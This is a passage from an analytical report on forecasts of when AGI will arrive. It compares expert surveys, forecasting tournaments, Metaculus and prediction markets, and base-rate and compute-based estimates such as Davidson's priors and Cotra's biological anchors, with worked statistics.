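The second milestone in these surveys is the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year the averaged curve reaches 50% for each milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
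| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. That was the published figure until AI Impacts tidied its code and data.)

In 2016 the expected wait for HLMI was 45 years, and by the end of 2024 it was 18. The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved thirteen years closer in a single year, during which ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI appeared. It then moved another five years closer. The wait therefore fell by 27 years while only about eight years passed, which counts against the idea that experts always predict AI to be the same number of years away.

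The 2023 shift toward earlier dates was probably a real change of opinion. Grace and colleagues found that expanding the invitation list from two venues to six made no notable difference to the answers. Even the half of respondents who gave probabilities, who tended to forecast later dates, expected a shorter wait than both halves combined had in 2022.

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it is unclear whether respondents had learned anything specific. Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. The expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. If researchers had estimated the date of HLMI by thinking through what machines would have to master, their forecasts for the narrower tasks should have changed more.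 The shift looks more like a change in general mood.

The average answers in the 2023 survey also contradict each other. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, three years later than their date for HLMI. But HLMI means outperforming people at every task, including mathematics, so it can't come first. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have been inconsistent.

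The 2024 survey is relevant to the twenty-year claim because it was the first in which the HLMI date fell before the end of 2046. HLMI is a demanding milestone, since "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery as well as thinking. Anyone who relies on the survey's 2042 date also has to account for its 2098 date.

### Tasks and occupations

The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. Among respondents who gave years in 2023, the median wait for an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left, so full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after.

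Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Portfolio reports that the gap was still unexplained in 2024.

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that nothing badly disrupts science, so respondents who fear a war or a collapse might give later dates for full automation. This can explain only a little of the gap. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI but only about 20% by 2051 for full automation. For disruption alone to turn 50% into 20%, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance that it would strike by mid-century and stop AI development entirely.

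The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to go. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" without those earlier questions. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the same occupation questions before the HLMI question.

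Respondents may also read the words differently from how AI Impacts meant them. "Occupation" brings to mind a nurse or an electrician, whose work involves manual tasks, customers and regulations, and some respondents may estimate when machines will actually take over the job, although the question asks only when they could. "Task" may bring to mind something short and self-contained, like an exam question. If so, the HLMI date is partly a forecast for the kind of work AI is already good at, and the later date for occupations is closer to what an employer would mean by replacing a worker. This fits the record in the previous section, where predictions about offices and hospitals failed and the one about a mathematics contest came true.

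Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, treats the two questions as different wordings of one. He notes that a purist might conclude that researchers have no stable opinion for a survey to measure. That seems close to the truth for the exact dates. The direction of change is better evidence, since the wording stayed nearly the same between surveys. But even the changes are noisy. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved about 25 years later, while the HLMI date barely changed.

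Articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely give a date for the later milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at twenty of them. Seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### How the arithmetic moves the result

Each step between the raw answers and the headline date involves a choice, and Adamczewski tried the alternatives.

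B illustrates his complaint about the gamma curve, which is that two adjustable numbers cannot match three answers. Some fits are far worse than B's. One respondent thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, cutting the chance of missing that date from one in ten to one in five thousand. Minimising squared gaps allows this because it treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which penalises false certainty heavily. It is −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one. He also built flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined result hardly moved, since most of the original fits were good enough.

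How the answers are averaged matters more. Averaging *years* doesn't work because a few enormous answers dominate the result. The mean answer was about 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI and about a million for full automation. Averaging *probabilities*, as AI Impacts does, has the opposite problem and nearly ignores extreme views. The mean of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the mean of 10% and 0.1% is still 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0%, but it fails on this survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the whole result.

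Adamczewski settled on the median: for each year, line up all the probabilities and take the middle one. He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. These are the results for 2023, with the years by which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%:

| Calculation | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
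| Both questions pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun puts full automation at 2110, close to the published 2116.)

Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that people gave to full automation by 2080 or 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean of two such clusters matches almost nobody's view, and it doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because most of the doubters' own probabilities must rise first, which takes centuries. The median reaches 80% as soon as half the respondents give a probability of at least 80%.

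The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the questions, rather than from a statistical correction. When Adamczewski applied his methods to each question separately, the middle dates stayed close to the published ones. Pooling reflects a judgement about the puzzle described in the previous section. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean.

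The choice of calculation makes a large difference to the twenty-year claim, even when applied to the same answers from the same researchers. For the 2023 survey, the usual calculation puts the chance of HLMI by the end of 2046 at just under 50%. Adamczewski's puts the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by then at just under 20%.

He also recommends showing how widely respondents differ, which may be his most useful suggestion. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Most researchers don't seem to realise how much they differ. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

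### Whether current methods are enough

Sceptics often cite a different survey, from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

This is good evidence of what researchers thought about one route to AGI. In early 2025, most respondents did not believe that larger models, more data and more chips would be enough to reach AGI, although many people then expected it to come about that way. Anyone who forecasts AGI simply by extending the growth of computing power has to address the respondents' doubts.

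But the question doesn't specify a date. A researcher who expects a new idea in 2029 and AGI in 2032 would answer "unlikely", and so would one who thinks AGI is centuries off. Hassabis listed abilities that today's systems lack and still expects AGI within two to three years, so he could have answered "unlikely" too. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. AI companies constantly change how they train models as well as scaling them up, and two people can disagree about whether the systems of late 2026 use the approaches of early 2025 or new ones.

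Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, gives the results of an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. In the poll, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought current methods sufficient. Yet 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, a total of 66%. At least 18% of the respondents must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. The sample is too small and too casually recruited to support strong conclusions about the field as a whole, but it shows that researchers can doubt scaling without expecting AGI to arrive late.

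### Who answers, and what they know

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If the 10% who replied gave high-level machine intelligence an average chance of 50% by 2042, and the other 90% would have given it an average of 35%, the average for everyone invited would be 36.5%.

A low response rate distorts the result only if people's views affect whether they answer, and the distortion could go either way. People who find advanced AI plausible may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably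 has too few of their researchers, who see the newest systems first. Nobody knows the size of either effect, and they may not cancel out.

A change in who responded could also look like a change of opinion. In 2023, respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. But to produce the whole five-year shift of 2024, their share of the sample would have had to rise by about 45 percentage points, which is hard to believe.

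A more basic objection, which Grace and colleagues concede, is that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Knowing how to train a neural network gives a person no practice in assigning probabilities and no special knowledge of the economics and politics that progress also depends on. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years. Some respondents may also not have been paying close attention. Asked how much slower AI would have advanced with half the money, data or computing power, so many answered exactly 0% or exactly 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect a misunderstanding.

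The modest case for these surveys is that researchers know what current systems can do and have watched the field develop, so their guesses are useful alongside other evidence, and that no established method works better. The record so far gives this case some support. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts with events and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, but that superforecasters, who are chosen for their skill at prediction, had been further off.

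## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction platforms

Forecasting panels, tournaments and online platforms try to improve on surveys such as the AI Impacts questionnaire, which a researcher answers once, without giving reasons or learning how the answer turned out. They put the same questions to the same people repeatedly, so that a shift in the average reflects a change of mind. They ask for written reasons, which other members can challenge. They score forecasts once the outcomes are known, and some admit only people with good scores. Superforecasters, for example, earned the name in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, which dealt mostly with near-term political events.

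Scoring also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster privately gives an event a 30% chance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting 30% gives her an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% to seem skeptical, or 50% to seem bold, her expected score is 0.25. Any number other than 30% gives her a worse expected score. But if the question is whether AGI will arrive by 2046, she may not be scored for twenty years.

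### Turning many forecasts into one

Suppose three people give AGI a 2%, a 20% and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The mean is 24% and the median is 20%. Many forecasting groups prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and turns the result back into a probability:

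- The odds are 0.0204, 0.25 and 1.
- Their product is 0.0051, and its cube root is 0.172.
- The combined probability is 0.172/1.172, or 15%.

The result is lower than the mean because this method gives more weight to extreme answers, and 2% is extreme when expressed as odds. The extra weight improves the forecast if the doubter knows something but worsens it if the doubter was careless. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small forecasting group that recruits mainly from the top of public leaderboards, dropped the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest, to guard against carelessness.

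The method used to combine forecasts matters more when forecasters disagree. Samotsvety (2023) published individual forecasts from eight members, who gave AGI a 20% to 40% chance of arriving by 2030. The mean and the geometric mean of odds both come to about 30%. The members' median dates are more spread out, from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety's headline date of 2041 is the mean of these dates, three years later than their median of 2038, because two members with late dates pull the mean up.

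Samotsvety put the chance of AGI at 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The group defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed person with access to experts. Four months earlier, Samotsvety (2022) had given AGI a 32% chance within twenty years. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and the group attributed the change to further thought, less reliance on historical base rates and time spent with the newest systems. The definition had also changed. The 2022 forecast was about AI that would transform the economy as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, and a machine could probably pass a Turing test well before that.

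Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the timeline literature, rated Samotsvety's forecast the best of those based on judgment. Samotsvety warned that its track record came mostly from questions that resolved within twelve months. The forecast was updated in 2023, but TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) dates that update to January 2026, so readers may not notice how old the forecast is.

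### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If superforecasters know how to predict and experts know the subject, four months of exchanging arguments should have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together.

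It didn't. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially moved the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will soon embarrass them. The groups disagreed most about AI, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute:

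| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Median date of "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI specialists only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

For the AGI columns, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by each date that AGI existed. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions well across many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Few participants answered these questions. At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of those experts specialised in AI.

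The experts' median for advanced AI falls just inside the twenty-year window, and the superforecasters' median falls fourteen years outside it. Both groups were very unsure, with 90% ranges of 2029 to 2097 for the experts and 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters.

In their written reasons, team members who forecast early dates pointed to the language models of the previous two years, to milestones that had fallen sooner than expected, and to the idea that larger models might need no new theory. Members who forecast late dates answered that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for 75 years, and that deep learning might be a dead end. One team described its disagreement as a choice between projecting from very recent trends and taking the long view. More discussion was unlikely to settle the disagreement, because both sides already knew the same facts.

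After the tournament the institute sent participants a further questionnaire, and the answers are hard to reconcile with the first set. The median superforecaster now gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, although those who had answered the Bostrom question had given about 21% by 2050. This may be because the new definition was stricter, requiring AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as much, or because many more people answered. Neither explains the forecasts of a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Superforecasters put the chance of such a year at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and experts put it at 16% and 10%. The chance by 2100 should not be lower, because it includes any such year before 2070. Even superforecasters, who were chosen for their skill with probabilities, gave inconsistent answers when the wording changed. In the question about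 2070, such growth was the definition of "transformative AI", while the question about 2100 was simply about growth.

The growth forecasts help in assessing the larger claim about near-unlimited capability. In the tournament, superforecasters gave Bostrom's AGI a 75% chance by 2100 but the burst of growth only 2.75%. Most of them evidently didn't expect AGI to cause that growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that have since resolved. The record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's long-run dates.

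### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. Every month it surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most questions have answers that anyone will be able to check, so LEAP can eventually show which panelists forecast accurately. Panelists also explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds.

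An early result was that experts disagreed, but not along professional lines, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and company staff's reputation for overselling it. When the institute compared the professions in pairs, question by question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20.

In its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, if two experts give central dates of 2040 and 2060 for some milestone, each with a standard deviation of ten years, their pooled forecast has a mean of 2050. The variance between the experts is 10² = 100 and the variance within each forecast is also 100, so the pooled standard deviation is √200, or about 14 years. If the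 experts agreed on the central date, the pooled standard deviation would fall only to ten years.

LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI with a demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition excludes mainly physical occupations such as plumbing and surgery. A system that outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but not a 90th-percentile psychotherapist would not qualify.

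LEAP's own panelists decide whether a system has met such a definition, and the question resolves "yes" when more than half of them agree that AGI exists. They estimated the chance that this would happen before 2100, and then the year in which it would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming this happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

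The institute's own heading for this result drops the condition and says that the median forecast is for AGI "by 2050". Multiplying the two answers gives a later date:

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance is about one in three by the end of 2046, the twenty-year deadline, and reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median expert may differ between the two questions.

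LEAP's date is later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' latest survey, even though HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI doesn't. The 90th-percentile standard may explain part of the gap. LEAP also defined AGI in terms of occupations, and AI Impacts' respondents gave much later dates whenever they were asked about occupations. The voting rule could add a few years too, since a panelist who expects AGI in 2045, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2048, should answer 2048. The institute has announced monthly surveys only through 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050.

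### The dispute over the three scenarios

The institute had already had trouble with forecasts about its panel's opinions. In LEAP's first round, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and develops new cancer cures by itself. The institute then asked panelists what percentage of LEAP members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

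The white paper originally presented these figures as probabilities, as if experts saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not the probability of the outcome. A panelist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The most likely share of votes is then 10%. The average over both futures is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is her best answer under LEAP's scoring rule because the rule penalises squared error. She could reasonably write either number, and she would write 20% if she misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress. At least one panelist admitted to misreading it this way.

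By early December the institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of *panelists* will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone rules on whether progress was rapid, and that a panel is a better judge than any one member. It also noted that the white paper's main findings rested on many other questions. Both points are fair, but the correction doesn't establish what respondents meant when they answered, so the 23% is best left out of comparisons of timelines.

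The critics also objected that panelists had no option slower than the slow scenario. That scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. One critic put the chance of all this by 2030 below one in a thousand. The institute replied that "best match" covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Panelists who disagree this much about current AI will interpret the same forecast differently.

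The 2026 question about AGI is better in that forecasters give the probability of a single event, so a percentage can mean only one thing. That event is a majority vote, so they are still forecasting what a group of people will say.

### Metaculus and the prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, change a forecast at any time and build up a score. About 1,900 people have forecast when the first "general AI" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Their median has moved a long way:

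| Forecast made in | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 |
| 2022 | 2037 |
| 2023 | 2033 |
| December 2024 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The first three dates come from the essay *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, and the February 2026 figure comes from a copy of the question page saved by Longterm Wiki. The latest is from Metaculus itself, where the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Over five years, the expected wait fell from 28 years to about four. But the median moved about two years later between the end of 2024 and early 2026, then more than two years earlier within months. The individual forecasters' dates moved in a similar way.

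According to Longterm Wiki, the question requires one system to pass four tests. The system must pass a very hard Turing test. It must average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions on dozens of academic subjects, with at least 75% on each subject. It must solve 90% of the programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt. It must also have the robotic skills to assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or equivalent. The date may depend on the robotics test, which has little to do with the other three. AI could be doing most office work while the question stayed open because robots weren't dexterous enough. A system could also pass all four tests and still be unable to do a job.

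Metaculus has a second question, on "weakly general" AI, with easier tests that include *Montezuma's Revenge* and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam. In July 2023 the median forecast was January 2026, down from October 2042 a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. January 2026 has passed, and the median is now September 2027. The delay may be due less to the limits of AI than to how little reason anyone has to build and announce a single system that passes all of these tests.

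On a third question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, with the middle half of forecasts between 8 and 117 months. Added to September 2027, the median gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and medians can't strictly be added, but the dates are consistent only if a superintelligence might be unable to build a model car, which the general AI question requires. The crowd is much more restrained about what follows AGI. It gives a 4.5% chance that anyone will have uploaded a human mind within five years of AGI, and expects the world economy to be growing by about 7% a year at that point. Fewer than a hundred people answered each of these two questions.

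A founder of Samotsvety, writing up the group's forecasts in 2022, personally gave Metaculus little weight. The founder argued that its scoring encouraged people to forecast quickly on many questions, and guessed that fewer than one in five of its AI forecasters had done work comparable to reading one long report on AI. Metaculus also did not restrict its forecast to people with good records. Even so, its crowd predicted earlier dates than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, and later revisions, on Metaculus and elsewhere, have mostly moved toward earlier dates.

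On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 40 cents for a contract that pays one dollar implies about a 40% chance of the event. TechBullion reports that in January 2026 traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, while Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9%. The Kalshi figure covers only OpenAI, so the implied chance that some company achieves AGI by 2030 must be at least as high. What a price means also depends on how the contract defines AGI. Manifold, another market, described AGI as able to perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". *Forecasting AGI*, an essay that compares the platforms, judges this definition more subjective than the Metaculus tests but closer to what people mean by the term.

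### Why distant dates are hard to forecast well

Prediction markets work because people who spot a wrong price can profit by correcting it, but over twenty years they mostly can't. If safe bonds yield 4% a year, 46 cents invested today grows to a dollar by the end of 2046, so nobody should pay more than 46 cents for a contract that is certain to pay one dollar then. Unless the market pays interest on the money it holds, even a certain event will be priced as if it had less than an even chance. A trader who thinks the price is only ten points too low has no reason to buy.

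Scored tournaments have a similar weakness. Before the persuasion tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit long-run questions badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Armstrong and Sotala had made much the same point about individuals who predict AGI. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve quickly, which is a different task. Their skill may carry over to long-run questions, but their poor forecasts of recent AI progress, which Todd documented, are a reason for doubt.

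Organisers have tried two substitutes. One is to reward people for predicting what a well-chosen group will say, since the group can answer now or in a few years. This gives forecasters a reason to take care, but it also rewards them for predicting conventional opinion. Someone with good grounds for thinking the whole panel is wrong, and will stay wrong until 2040, loses points by saying so.

The other approach is to ask about something near and measurable that should move with the distant event. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model whose figure was just over three hours. Panelists who were too cautious can learn from feedback that fast. How much they should change their dates for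 AGI depends on how closely progress on long software tasks tracks progress on everything else AGI requires, which is disputed.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post of November 2026. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own tests, found that professional forecasters were still ahead as recently as May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with an old human result. Good Judgment sells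 superforecasters' services, but its objection was correct, and the institute had listed the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. Live contests have also been close. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

This doesn't yet make AI better than humans at forecasting AI progress, which both have underestimated. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that prompting the system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises all its numbers without working through what those views imply. However, AI might make it possible to avoid the long wait for feedback. An experimenter could build an AI without any information about recent decades, ask it to forecast them, and score the answers the same day.

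## Estimates from base rates and computing power

Surveys and panels collect opinions, and it is often hard to tell what those opinions are based on. Two other methods calculate a date from inputs that anyone can inspect and change. One starts from how long difficult technologies usually take to develop. The other estimates how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI and when somebody could afford it. Neither method uses measurements of what current systems can do. This is a serious omission, but it also means the estimates don't depend on how impressive the latest model is.

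### Seventy years without success

AI research began at Dartmouth College in 1956, and AGI has been one of its aims ever since. By the end of 2026, researchers will have tried for seventy years without success. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to turn that record into a probability. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and applying his rule to AGI means treating each year of research the same way.

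Let p be the chance of success in the very first year, as someone might have judged it before the work began. After n years of failure, the chance for the following year has fallen to 1/(n + 1/p). To get the chance of success within the next m years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the product from one. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1).

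Laplace's own version has p = 1/2. With n = 70 and m = 20, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2046 is 20/91, or about 22%. With p = 1/300, the chance is 20/389, or about 5%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, explained why 1/2 is a bad choice. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. If we count months instead of years, the figure rises to 99%, though nothing about the research has changed. A starting guess that is far too optimistic stays too optimistic even after decades of failure, so p has to come from experience with other projects. Davidson used four kinds:

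- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative reading was a 25% chance within a century, or p = 1/300. An optimistic reading gave 1/50.
- **Developments that transform work and society.** If history contains only two of these, p should be below about 1/130.
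- **Other transformative technologies now in development.** Giving each of them a high chance would imply several technological revolutions per decade, so p should be below about 1/100.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had solved about one in 170 of the open ones each year. These are the best data of the four and, in Davidson's view, the least relevant.

He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought reasonable people could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more.

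The seventy years of failure to build AGI matter less than sceptics suppose. If the yearly chance of success was 1/300 in 1956, those failures lower it only to 1/370. The record of failure alone can't justify giving AGI almost no chance of arriving in the next twenty years, because that conclusion also requires a starting assumption, as of 1956, that AGI would take many centuries.

### Counting effort instead of years

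A year offers a better chance of success when thousands of people work on AI than when a few dozen do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He estimated that this total was growing by 11% a year, while American research as a whole had typically grown by 4.3%. A calendar year of AI research then contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. Seventy past years count as 175 and the next twenty as 50, and the formula gives 50/(175 + 50 + 299), or 9.5%. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, but the failures make little difference when p is so small.

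Counting trials by computing power raises the estimate further. A trial is then a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, in which an AI system learns from data. Davidson estimated that five doublings of computation were worth one doubling of research effort, which makes each doubling of computation worth about 3.3 ordinary years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. If the largest run cost $100 billion by 2036, and computing became a hundred times cheaper by then, sixteen calendar years would contain about seventy years' worth of trials. On those assumptions, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 13%, compared with 4% when he counted calendar years.

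His overall estimate combined the three ways of counting and an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible. It came to an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100.

The rule implausibly makes the chance of AGI highest in the first year and lower every year after, so that AGI was likelier in 1957 than in 2027. This flaw matters less than it seems to. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. With the chance of success in the first century fixed at 25%, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

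The larger problem is everything the method leaves out. Davidson's imagined forecaster went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual figures on researchers and computers, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. A person who has used a chatbot knows more than that. Suppose that recent progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2046 as in a world where it doesn't. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by ten:

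| First-year chance p | AGI by 2046, from base rates | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 22% | 74% |
| 1/100 | 11% | 54% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 35% |
| 1/1000 | 2% | 16% |

The factor of ten is invented, and the results depend a good deal on it. But the table shows how someone could accept Davidson's base rate and still think AGI by 2046 fairly likely. It also shows that a low base rate justifies asking for more evidence but doesn't justify ignoring it.

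### How much computation the brain suggests

Older forecasts based on hardware compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. Muehlhauser gave this approach very little weight in 2016. Estimates of the brain's speed differed by many orders of magnitude. One method, associated with Hans Moravec, implied that computing power equal to a brain's already cost about $3 an hour, yet nobody had a human-level program to run on it.

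Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead how much computation it would take to *train* such a program. In modern AI the training process finds most of the software, so computing power can partly replace a programmer's insight. Her target was a single "transformative model", many copies of which would amount to transformative AI. She measured the requirement in floating-point operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic, and assumed the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knew the true requirement, she took six estimates from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

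| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
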